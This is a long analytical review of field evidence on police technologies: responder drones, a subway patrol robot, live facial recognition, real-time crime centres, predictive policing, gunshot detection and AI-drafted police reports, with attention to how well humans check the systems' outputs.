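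Almost half of the drones arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. The median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call for drones and 12.3 minutes for patrol. When the police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, pilots decided that nobody needed to attend. These figures resemble the department's own and have the same limits, because they describe what happened when a drone flew and do not compare those calls with similar ones where none did.

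Mourtgos also found that response times improved overall, even on calls where no drone flew, which suggests that drones freed officers for other work. However, the university does not report how large the improvement was or explain what the researchers randomised. There were only about 127 cancellations (19.5% of 652 calls), or less than one a day. A spare patrol car could help a busy district on a bad evening, but it would be surprising if so few cancellations sped up the whole county's response by much.

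Mourtgos describes the early results with cautious optimism. He and his colleagues have also completed a study measuring how long officers in a large urban department take to resolve incidents. They planned to publish it in summer 2026 and to address workload, use of force and cost.

San Francisco police designed a trial that deals more directly with pilots choosing which calls get a drone. Coles (2026) registered the plan as *Trial Phoenix* in March, and the registry published it on 1 April. Commanders approved a list of lower-priority call types that a drone might handle. For each such call in one police district, the pilot would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The department expected about 2,500 eligible calls a month there and 2,200 in a comparison district without the drones. It planned to run the trial from 18 May to 31 August 2026 and to measure how long callers waited,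 how long calls took to clear and how they ended.

Flipping a coin to decide whether to send a drone is a good idea because it stops pilots from picking the calls they expect to go well. A computer would be safer, since a pilot who wants to fly can quietly flip the coin again. Comparing calls within the district could also understate the benefit. If drones free some officers, those officers will reach the other calls sooner, and calls with and without drones will look more alike. Comparing with the second district helps, but commanders chose both districts partly for practical reasons, so they may differ in other ways.

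How the calls ended will be hard to interpret. If drone pilots conclude more often than patrol officers that nothing was wrong, the drones may be sparing officers wasted trips, or the pilots may be missing things that an officer at the door would notice. Because the trial covers only lower-priority calls, it would also provide little evidence about calls involving armed suspects, which departments cite most often in favour of drones.

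### A subway robot and its escort

Police have fewer results from ground robots on patrol. New York tried one in the Times Square subway station for about half of 2023. Mayor Eric Adams said it would not need bathroom or meal breaks. The robot weighed 400 pounds, stood roughly five feet tall, and had cameras and a help button for passengers.

Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that people rarely saw the robot leave its charging pad or move about without a human beside it. The city did not bring it back after the trial. Critics pointed out that the station already had surveillance cameras.

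Having an officer escort the robot removes most of the case for using it to save staff. The officer can watch the platform as the robot does, and can also answer a tourist's question or intervene in a fight, which the robot cannot do. The help button did not replace a person either, because somebody still had to respond when a passenger pressed it. The trial might have saved time if one person had supervised several robots remotely, but it seems to have used at least as much human attention as it supplied.

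A drone can reach a scene before a car, but a patrol robot can't. In a subway station, a fixed camera is cheaper than a robot, and an officer can do more. Bomb-disposal robots make more sense because they keep people away from danger, though they do have accidents. In 2011 a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, but none exploded.

The Policing Project at New York University's law school recommends that a human oversee any police robot's interactions and be accountable for them, even if the robot moves by itself. It also wants police to tell the public where patrol robots will go and why, partly so that residents can see whether some neighbourhoods are getting robots while others get officers. An escort satisfies the first recommendation very well but uses up the staff time the robot was supposed to save.

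### Objections to sending drones to routine calls

Civil liberties groups worry less about police sending drones to shootings than about their use on other calls and for surveillance. Beryl Lipton of the EFF told the Washington Post that drone cameras can see things officers normally cannot. Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that police could use drones to watch protests, immigration courthouses or people travelling to another state for health care. TechSpot reports that an analysis of Chula Vista's drone flights found that many were for calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. In Fresno, a lieutenant said the drones' recorded announcements were useful for clearing homeless people from private property.

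Departments usually say that their drones answer calls and do not patrol. Montgomery County promises this in *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*, and also says that its pilots keep the camera pointed at the horizon on the way to a call and start recording only when they arrive. Its policy forbids pilots from intentionally filming inside private buildings without a warrant or an emergency. In Arlington, Texas, the head of the police aviation unit told KERA News that pilots do not record on the way and that the department logs every flight for possible audit (*Arlington police use drones when responding to some calls*, 2025).

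The rules about cameras are useful because an auditor can check them against the video. The promise to fly only to calls restricts pilots less than it seems to, because Redmond's chief lets them fly to any call for service, and people call the police about almost anything. A flight that answers a report can also be surveillance in the ordinary sense. In Brookhaven, a pilot redirected an airborne drone to a car wash after a report of drug dealing, then filmed two sales while officers watched the livestream and prepared to stop the buyers.

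Routine flights also affect some neighbourhoods more than others. Brookhaven began its programme only in high-crime areas, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Brookhaven police expand drone first responder program*, and Montgomery County chose launch sites with many calls and more crime. Police can fairly say that people in these places ask for help most often, but the drone often films someone other than the caller, and neighbours who never called may have a camera over their street several times a week. This is close to what Joh predicted for heavily policed areas.

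In *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, a review from a UC Berkeley law centre, Maftah (2026) advised Berkeley not to buy a drone as first responder (DFR) system. Maftah found that 78% of San Francisco's police drone missions concerned property crime and that flights clustered in four areas with many poor and minority residents, including the Tenderloin and Bayview. Maftah also objected that Berkeley's draft policy set no measures of success.

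One of the review's arguments is much weaker. The review compared San Francisco crimes for which police often used drones with crimes for which they rarely did, and found that the share of cases solved improved more in the second group. But when arson is excluded, the drone group did slightly better. The review says the comparison cannot establish cause, but its summary still presents the numbers as evidence against drones.

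Critics have a stronger point about who checks the programme. The lieutenant who manages Montgomery County's drones is also responsible for auditing them. The county publishes a record of every flight, so outsiders can do some of the checking, but they cannot see the video or the calls that pilots declined. Jay Stanley of the ACLU suggests that independent oversight bodies and local governments should impose strict limits.

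The EFF also wants police to consult residents before buying drones. Montgomery County held public meetings in the summer of 2023 and launched its program that November. In St. Louis, the first drone took off within hours of the police commissioners approving the rules. They voted four to one, with the mayor objecting to the privacy protections, the level of public participation and the short time for review.

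## Field evidence on live facial recognition and real-time crime centres

Officers who act on a live facial recognition alert usually find out within minutes whether it was right, because they can ask the person for identification, whereas a drone pilot may never find out whether a description given over the radio was right. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes the alerts, errors and arrests from each deployment. These records are some of the best field evidence on how well police check a machine's output, although they leave out a good deal.

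### From the watchlist to the street

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for England and Wales, normally requires an officer of at least superintendent rank to approve a request to deploy the cameras. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the three situations in which the Met allows a deployment, which are at a crime or missing-person hotspot, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London.

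Staff then build the watchlist. For a crime hotspot, it can include people whom local police suspect of the main types of offence committed there and people whom the force suspects of serious crimes. In the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), nearly all the lists have between 16,800 and 18,800 entries. On 6 January the list for Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 and the list for Harrow, in the north-west, had 16,834. Lists this close in size probably share most of their names, and it is hard to believe that anyone considered whether each person was likely to visit a particular high street.

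British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, describes much shorter watchlists of several hundred to a few thousand people. It normally restricts them to people who police suspect are near the deployment.

The software then compares each passing face with every face on the watchlist. The Met set the alert threshold at a similarity score of 0.64 for every deployment in its 2026 record. If a face does not match, the software immediately deletes its biometric data and blurs the face on the operator's screen. An alert shows the face from the street beside the one from the watchlist.

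British Transport Police divide the check between two people. An operator trained on the software monitors and assesses each alert. An engagement officer on the street also looks at the two images, considers whether lighting, crowding or the person's appearance could have caused an error, and makes the final decision about whether to approach. In London, engagement officers make this judgement, and the operator mainly keeps the system working and supports them. Immigration Enforcement, which also uses the technology, calls this step "adjudication" in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy*.

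| Step | Who can reject the match or stop the process |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The authorising officer can refuse the deployment or demand changes |
| Watchlist | Staff who compile the list can leave someone out |
| Alert | Nobody; the software applies a threshold set in advance |
| Check of the two images | The operator can advise against a stop, and the engagement officer can reject the match |
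| Approach | The engagement officer can end the encounter after talking to the person |
| Arrest or release | The officer can release the person, and needs more than the alert to arrest, search or detain them |
| Any time during the deployment | A ranking supervisor at the scene or in command can review it, and the tactical commander can end it |

Only the people who compile the watchlist can easily protect someone who should not be on it. If a court has already dealt with a man's case but his photograph is still on the list, the software will match him correctly, both reviewers will agree, and his passport will confirm his identity, even though he should have been removed from the list.

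The second look at the images also adds less than it could, because the operator and the engagement officer are likely to make the same mistakes. Both see the same pair of images, know that the software has matched them, and can discuss them. The laboratory experiments suggest that they would do better if each recorded a judgement alone, but there is no time for that when a person is walking towards a station entrance.

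Under British Transport Police's policy, an alert should not automatically lead to an approach, but officers are "generally expected to engage" if their review supports it. They can ask questions, but refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime.

Staffing limits how many alerts police can handle. British Transport Police warn that an overlong watchlist may produce more alerts than officers can manage. This rarely seems to happen in London, where the Met's 2026 deployments produced about ten alerts each, or roughly one every half hour. One session in Croydon in April produced 18 alerts in under two and a half hours, while officers in Leytonstone went more than four hours without any one day in August. The Met is adding fixed cameras in the West End but will switch them on only when officers are present, according to Local Government Lawyer.

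### What researchers saw in the London trials

The Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. University of Essex researchers observed the last six, starting in Stratford in June 2018, and joined officers in the control rooms. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) records how officers responded to 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

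Nearly two-thirds of the people police stopped were the wrong people. Good Morning America's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* reported that over 80% of the suspects were innocent, because police had confirmed only eight of the 42 matches. This slightly overstates the result, since the unconfirmed matches include four people whom police lost and never identified, and 16 whom officers let pass without checking who they were.

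By the same counts, officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts, or just over half, if all 16 rejections were correct. Even so, most of the stops they made were mistaken. Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless something counted against it. Under British Transport Police's current policy, the expectation to engage is milder because it applies only after a review, but it pushes officers in the same direction.

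In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (2021), Fussey and two other sociologists, Davies and Innes, return to the trials and add observations from the other large British trial, in South Wales. They argue that police discretion and the technology shape each other. Police choose whose photographs go on the list, where the camera points and which alerts get a response, so the system's results partly reflect their choices. The system in turn determines which few of several thousand passers-by the officers look at closely.

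They call the result "bureaucratic suspicion". US and British law both give weight to what an officer notices, such as a wanted man in a crowd. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the article, when the software raises an alert, the initial recognition does not come from the officer's own discretion. The officer begins with a person already marked as suspicious and looks for reasons to agree or disagree. Joh worried that officers would lose the skill of spotting suspicious behaviour. An engagement officer may have no occasion to use that skill, because the alert is based on a list rather than on anything the person did.

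The article is persuasive about how an alert frames an encounter, but observation of two early trials cannot show how often the framing changed an officer's decision. Officers in London did reject more than a third of the alerts. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) drew on the views of 26 frontline British officers and found both concern and scepticism about the technology. Officers probably found it easy to be sceptical when most alerts were wrong, whereas an officer who joined in 2025 has had a very different experience of the software.

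South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of London's total in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure came from only a handful of alerts, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Better software probably explains most of it. Critics should not quote error rates from the 2018 and 2019 trials as though they described current systems.

### Two ways to count a false alert

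Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. They deployed it 100 times at 43 locations, with a watchlist of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. During a press conference about the trial, the system flagged a woman in the crowd who was wanted for failing to appear in court.

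The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which nine were wrong. It gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 3.1%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.00065% is the share of all scanned faces that set off a false alert, or one in every 153,000, which is useful to someone deciding whether to worry about walking past the van. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, and in Western Australia about one alert in 32 was. That rate leaves out the 1.38 million people who set off no alert, because the officer never had to make a decision about them.

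The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If the Western Australian police had scanned the same number of faces in places where a tenth as many watchlisted people went, they would have had about 28 correct alerts and still about nine false ones, so roughly a quarter of the alerts would have been wrong. Officers would have needed to be much more suspicious of each alert, even though the software was equally accurate.

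London's figures show the same gap. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. South West Londoner reports that 0.56% of alerts in 2025 were false, which is still low but almost 2,000 times higher. Adding up the Met's records for January to mid-October 2026 gives a very similar result.

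| | Western Australia, June–October 2026 | London, January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | 1.38 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 292 | 2,878 |
| Known false alerts | 9 | 17 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.00065% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Arrests | 122 | 1,496 |

An alert in Western Australia was about five times as likely to be wrong as one in London, but most of this difference comes from Western Australia's lower rate of correct alerts, not from the software. London's cameras produced one correct alert for about every 1,600 faces, and Western Australia's produced one for about every 4,900. At London's rate, the Western Australian police would have had about 850 correct alerts, and their nine false ones would have been about 1% of the total.

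The Met's count of 17 false alerts is also a minimum. Its records list another 49 alerts as "true" but unconfirmed, presumably because officers believed the match but never established who the person was. If all 49 were wrong, which is unlikely, 2.3% of the alerts would have been false.

### Whether the human check has improved

At the 2026 rate, live facial recognition in London produces about one false alert every 17 deployments. An engagement officer could work for weeks and see only correct alerts. The laboratory findings on rare errors and close lookalikes suggest that the officer would then find it hard to reject a false alert.

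The Met reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested nobody. If officers did not stop the four because they had rejected the match, their image checks caught 40% of the false alerts, compared with just over half in the trials. Ten cases are far too few to show that reviewers have got worse, especially since the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, but there is no sign that they have got better. Police stop far fewer misidentified people than in 2019 because the software makes far fewer mistakes.

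The conversation on the street seems to be the more reliable check. The officer can compare the photograph with the person's face, ask questions and look at documents, and in that year this apparently resolved all six cases without an arrest. It is also the only check that burdens the person wrongly matched, who has to explain to a police officer that they are not the person in the photograph.

Police could directly measure how well reviewers check the images by having volunteers walk past the camera and planting known false matches for them among the real alerts. Police would learn more about the reviewers from a few dozen of these trials than from several years of real alerts, because false alerts have become so rare in normal use.

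### What the counts leave out

On 23 February 2024, police near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a youth violence prevention group. Facial recognition software had matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted whether they had the right man. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson said the experience left him angry and distressed. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents.

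A table of false alerts would count this encounter as a single false alert, the same as a passer-by whom officers looked at and ignored. The case also shows that a reviewer's doubt does not help much if officers leave the person flagged to resolve it. The officers suspected Thompson because of a match they did not fully believe, and he had to produce the evidence against it.

Thompson later received a settlement from the Met. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the policy the force had adopted in September 2024, and lost in April 2026. The court had to decide whether the policy left officers so much discretion that they could act arbitrarily. Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not judging the merits of the technology, so the ruling is not evidence of how accurately officers check alerts. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live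 Facial Recognition*, the force described its safeguards as strong and said that none of its 12 false alerts in 2025 had led to an arrest.

The counts also do not show which groups the errors affect. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If the share was half, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, falling to about 1% if the share was 40%.

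The software may not be the cause of such an imbalance. The Met says the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. But fair software can still produce unequal errors if police use it mostly in certain areas. The London Assembly (2026) reports that Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, found that over half of London's deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the city's average. A watchlist with many Black faces would have a similar effect, since people are most likely to be mistaken for someone who resembles them.

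The records also omit missed matches, when someone on the watchlist walks past the camera without triggering an alert. British Transport Police warn that crowds can make these more common. The people supervising the system cannot notice them, because the software blurs every face that does not trigger an alert and deletes its biometric data. The blurring protects the public well, but it means that human review can correct only false alerts. To estimate how often the software misses people, a force would have to put volunteers on a watchlist, send them past the camera in ordinary crowds and count the alerts.

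Even a correct alert may achieve little. In London, 1,051 of the 2,878 alerts in 2026 ended with "no action", and the records do not include the reasons. Some of these people were probably on the list because of court-imposed conditions and were obeying them. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in the previous year's results were not wanted for arrest. The police reply that checking such people is useful. In July 2025 an alert in Lewisham led officers to a registered sex offender who was using a private browsing application that a court had forbidden, and he went to prison for 20 months. The software identified him, but the officers had to decide what to inspect and whether he had broken the order, and no published accuracy figure covers such decisions.

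### The analyst with many kinds of alert

An engagement officer handles one kind of alert and can check it by talking to someone, whereas an analyst in a real-time crime centre handles several kinds in the same shift and usually cannot check any of them in person.

Each source needs a different check. For a number-plate hit, the analyst should confirm that the software read the plate in the photograph correctly, that the vehicle is the right make and colour, and that the entry is still current. These checks are quick but important. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a Black family at gunpoint after a plate reader flagged their car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number. Drone video requires continuous attention, and a gunshot alert comes with no picture to check it against.

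The fan-out calculation applies here too. Suppose an analyst's hour is filled by 20 plate hits that take a minute each to check and four serious calls that take ten minutes each. If a drone then arrives over a fight, the analyst has to neglect something, and a plate check is the easiest thing to drop. Patrol officers would still get the hit and might reasonably assume that someone had checked it.

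Analysts also choose what to look for. In the 1990s, the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed camera operators in three British control rooms. The operators disproportionately followed young men and Black people, often because of their appearance rather than their behaviour. Alerts could reduce this by directing attention to particular vehicles and events, but the habit could also persist, since an analyst given a vague description still has to decide who on screen might fit it.

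Evaluations of real-time crime centres have mostly measured whether police clear more crimes, usually by arresting or charging someone. Rob Guerette and Kimberly Przeszlowski found that police in Miami were more likely to clear violent crimes when the city's centre had helped. In Chicago, where police opened centres in different districts at different times, Rachael Arietti found that clearance rates improved, more for property crime than for violent crime.

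The Miami comparison has the same weakness as the figures on drone calls, because analysts can help most in cases where there is evidence to find, such as footage from a working camera. Guerette and Przeszlowski matched similar cases to reduce this problem, but matching cannot remove differences that the police records do not capture.

Arietti's comparison of districts avoids much of that difficulty, so it is the better evidence that the centres help. However, Chicago's centres brought new technology and working methods along with the analysts, so the analysts' separate contribution is unknown. Clearance rates also do not measure whether the analysts' leads were accurate. An arrest of the wrong person can clear a case, and the rates do not count wrong leads that send officers to question an innocent driver.

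Researchers know much less about the strain on analysts. Studies of emergency call-takers have found raised levels of post-traumatic stress, and analysts may face a similar risk, since they watch events that call-takers only hear. A centre could use its own software to track workload by recording how many alerts arrive each hour, how long an analyst spends on each and which ones nobody opens. Auditors could then check a sample of the unopened alerts and of the leads analysts passed on to see how many of each were correct.

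## Field evidence on crime prediction, gunshot detection and machine-drafted reports

Vendors sell crime forecasts, gunshot detectors and report-drafting software as ways to save police time or direct it better. But someone has to patrol the forecast area, search the street after an alert or check the draft. This work can involve different people or happen at different times, so it is easy to leave out when counting the time saved.

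### How a forecast becomes a patrol

A place-based forecast maps the small areas where software predicts the most crime during a coming shift. HunchLab, which Philadelphia police tested in 2015 and 2016, divided the city into squares 500 feet across, each little more than a city block. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* that the software learned from several years of crime records and could also use the time of day, recent crimes nearby, the location of bus stops and schools, and residents' incomes. It estimated the number of crimes for each square and marked the squares with the highest estimates on a map that staff could print at the district station.

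The forecast did not include instructions for officers, so the researchers and the police department tested three sets. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about three forecast squares at roll call and went there when they had time. The second group also assigned a marked car to the squares, and the third an unmarked car. The fourth had no access to the forecasts. The experiment covered daytime property crime for three months, then evening violent crime for another three after the districts were reshuffled among the groups.

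| Patrol instruction | Property crime compared with no forecasts | Violent crime compared with no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call notice only | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Notice and a marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Notice and an unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for marked cars and property crime ran from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. Ratcliffe and colleagues call the 31% reduction modest evidence that visible patrols in forecast areas deter crime. This is plausible, because other experiments have found that patrolling hot spots reduces crime. But treating the 31% as a real effect would also require explaining why violent crime was 56% higher where officers had only heard about the squares, and chance could easily account for both. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to such research,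 concludes that overall the experiment did not have its intended effects on crime.

Even if the 31% reduction was real, it would have prevented few crimes. In the districts without forecasts, the chosen squares and the blocks around them had 68 property crimes in 450 shifts. At that rate, a marked car that cut crime by 31% would prevent about one crime every three weeks if it patrolled one shift a day. The software did better than chance, since these areas had 14% of the crimes in about 7% of the territory. Many experienced officers believed they could have picked better squares, but the experiment did not test this.

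### What officers and analysts did with forecasts

Researchers rode in the assigned cars on 101 shifts. In the daytime phase, at least half of the cars they observed were in the target squares during only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. The squares were too small to patrol without leaving them, and officers could also leave to help colleagues.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, describe what officers said on these rides. Two complained that a killing had happened about a block outside their square and that the map had not changed in the days afterwards. Others thought no computer could predict human behaviour, or wanted to choose the squares themselves. Officers readily accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data, perhaps because a map of past crimes leaves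 them to decide where to go.

Officers also objected that the patrols made them miss calls. The department provided no extra staff or cars for the experiment, so each car assigned to the squares left one fewer for emergencies elsewhere. One officer, with ten jobs waiting, scoffed at the idea of patrolling a square. A pair of officers got angrier with each call they could not take. The researchers acknowledge that response times outside the squares may have increased, but they did not measure them.

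A few officers found the squares useful. One discovered streets she had never patrolled in several years in the district, and others had time to talk to residents. This is some evidence against the fear that forecasts will erode local knowledge. But a pair assigned to prevent violence told a woman to stop begging outside a shop and sent children indoors because of a curfew. Patrolling a forecast area can bring police into contact with people who have nothing to do with the predicted crime, and a study that counts only crimes will not record these encounters.

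The sociologist Sarah Brayne found similar resistance in Los Angeles, where officers received maps from a program called PredPol. A captain told her that a typical response was "I've been working here 10 years!" In a later article with Angèle Christin, Brayne described officers dragging their feet and obscuring data, partly because they feared that managers would use the technology to monitor them.

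In the Netherlands, intelligence officers changed the forecasts before patrol officers saw them. Lauren Waardenburg and two colleagues spent 31 months studying how Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System, a national forecasting tool. The intelligence officers at first passed its predictions to police managers, then began to interpret them, and eventually substituted their own judgement. Neither they nor the managers could see how the algorithm reached its results. The intelligence officers may have improved the forecasts, but an audit of the algorithm alone would not have tested what managers received. The selective adherence suggested by the experiment with Dutch officers could also have occurred earlier, when the intelligence officers interpreted the predictions.

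Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company behind it closed at the end of 2023. ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection company, bought HunchLab in 2018, renamed itself SoundThinking and was still selling a successor to HunchLab, ResourceRouter, in 2025. Amnesty International UK reported that year that 32 British forces had used place-based forecasting. The UK government has since announced a crime-prediction map of England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030.

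### Who decides that a sound was a gunshot

When ShotSpotter's software flags a sound, a reviewer at the company listens to it and decides whether to alert the police. The reviewer can also add details, such as signs of several shooters. In Chicago, according to the city's Office of Inspector General in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the alert then appeared on officers' phones and on screens in the dispatch office and the district's crime centre. An analyst at the centre reported it to the dispatchers, who sent a patrol, though officers could also go straight to the scene.

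Chicago gave gunshot detection alerts the same priority as 911 calls about a threat to life, according to a draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024). Officers had to search within 25 metres of each alert's location for victims, witnesses and evidence.

The company's reviewer decides whether armed officers rush to a street but may never learn whether the decision was right. If the officers find nothing, the noise may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and left. Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded an outcome for 41,830. They reported evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, about 11% of those with an outcome. This percentage doesn't measure the system's accuracy, because police may find no evidence of a real shot. ShotSpotter's website gave an accuracy rate of 97%, but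 Topper and Ferrazares say nobody had independently tested that figure.

The inspector general could match 1,056 alerts to police stops, which involved 1,740 people. Police patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. Some officers also cited the general frequency of alerts to justify stops, the unplanned use that Joh discussed. In one such case, a man swore at passing officers and gave them the finger. They noticed a heavy object in his pocket, stopped him and found no weapon. They wrote that they had believed the object might be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby.

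Alerts also give officers less information than many 911 calls, in which the caller may describe a person or a car. The inspector general cites a study in St. Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the city installed sensors, while calls reporting gunfire fell by about 30%, leaving officers with fewer descriptions from witnesses.

### Longer waits for other callers

Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares used this gradual rollout to estimate how the alerts affected people who called 911. They compared the change in response times in each district after it received sensors with the change over the same period in districts that did not yet have them. In simplified form, their model is:

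response time = *β* × sensors + call type + district + date + hour + error

Here "sensors" is 1 if the district's sensors are on and 0 otherwise. The next four terms adjust for calls, places and times that have slower responses anyway, so *β* is the average delay associated with the sensors. The city chose its most violent districts first, but the districts can differ as long as their response times would have changed in parallel without the sensors. The times showed no sign of diverging beforehand.

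In the published version of the study, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) report that, for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. The draft estimated very similar effects for all of the most urgent calls from 2016 to 2022. The delays in the draft added about one minute to a five-minute wait for dispatch and two minutes to a 13-minute wait for arrival. About 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% drop means roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

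Chicago police responded to about 70 alerts a day, spent about 20 minutes at each and usually sent three or more officers, which took roughly 75 officer-hours a day. The dispatch delay was 27% when a district had fewer officers than usual and 14% when it had more. Arrivals were nearly three minutes later on the shift from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. but hardly changed on the morning shift, when there were fewer alerts. A police chief could therefore reduce the harm by adding officers in the evening, but their pay would add to the cost of using the sensors.

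Officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of the calls, so the study's dispatch estimates are more reliable than its arrival estimates. Chicago was also opening district crime centres around the same time, with forecasting software that could have changed where officers patrolled. But allowing for the centres made little difference to the results, and Topper and Ferrazares cite research that found the software changed patrols in only two districts. The link to staffing and the number of alerts is also hard to explain unless the alerts caused at least some of the delay.

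These drawbacks might be acceptable if the alerts saved enough lives. In Kansas City, they arrived an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same shooting, which could matter to someone who is bleeding. Sensors can also detect shots that nobody reports. But an evaluation summarised by the National Institute of Justice found that Kansas City police were 15% more likely to classify an alert as unfounded than a 911 call. Areas with sensors did not have more solved cases or fewer gunshot victims than comparison areas. In Chicago, Topper and Ferrazares found no lasting change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or the number of victims.

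Chicago police districts each averaged 73 top-priority 911 calls a day, and those with gunshot sensors had about six alerts a day. For each alert, therefore, roughly a dozen people with other emergencies waited about two minutes longer, probably without knowing why.

Chicago ended its contract in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police then responded 4.2 minutes faster on average to the most urgent calls other than gunfire in areas that had had sensors. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) says the analysis covered the six months after the shutdown and found no evidence that the shutdown had increased violent crime. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the analysis has no published method and does not account for seasons.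 The objection about seasons is a good one, because those six months were mostly autumn and winter. The improvement was also about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares had attributed to the sensors, so something else probably contributed.

### Editing a report instead of writing it

Axon's Draft One uses body-camera audio to draft police reports. The officer corrects the draft, copies it into the police report and signs it. The Associated Press (2024) described how AI wrote the first draft of a report for Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant, after he had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes.

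An officer can change any part of a draft but has to notice an error to correct it. A microphone does not pick up a nod or show where people were standing. EFF asks whether the software might interpret "yeah", said only to show that someone is listening, as agreement or even a confession. In Heber City, Utah, software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. That kind of error is easy to spot, but an officer could more easily miss a false "yes" in an otherwise accurate account of a conversation.

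The surest way to find such an error is to compare the draft with the recording. For Gilmore's search, that would take up to an hour, and he could have written the report himself in 45 minutes. The time an officer saves therefore depends partly on how much of the draft the officer checks.

*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of Axon's Draft One by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, found that the software did not significantly change how long officers took to write reports. The trial covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department. Some vendors have claimed that AI cuts report-writing time by 80% to 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Adams, a former officer, had expected Draft One to save time but doubted the 82% saving in an Axon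 testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado.

One trial in one department can't rule out time savings elsewhere. Newer language models probably write better drafts, but better drafts don't make a recording quicker to check. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because it did not save the time they had hoped it would. According to EFF, their deputy chief told Alaska Public Media that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time saved.

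Supervisors who approve reports may not know which ones need this extra checking. In a newer study by Adams and colleagues, described by the ACLU of Oregon, 92 officers ranked sergeant or above read 80 reports, 20 of which Draft One had helped to write. They averaged 22 years' experience in approving reports, but their guesses about which ones involved AI were no better than a coin flip. They also rated the reports for accuracy and other qualities, but without the recording a reader can judge only whether a report is believable. Adams said that on objective measures of the text, AI was better "in a narrow sense".

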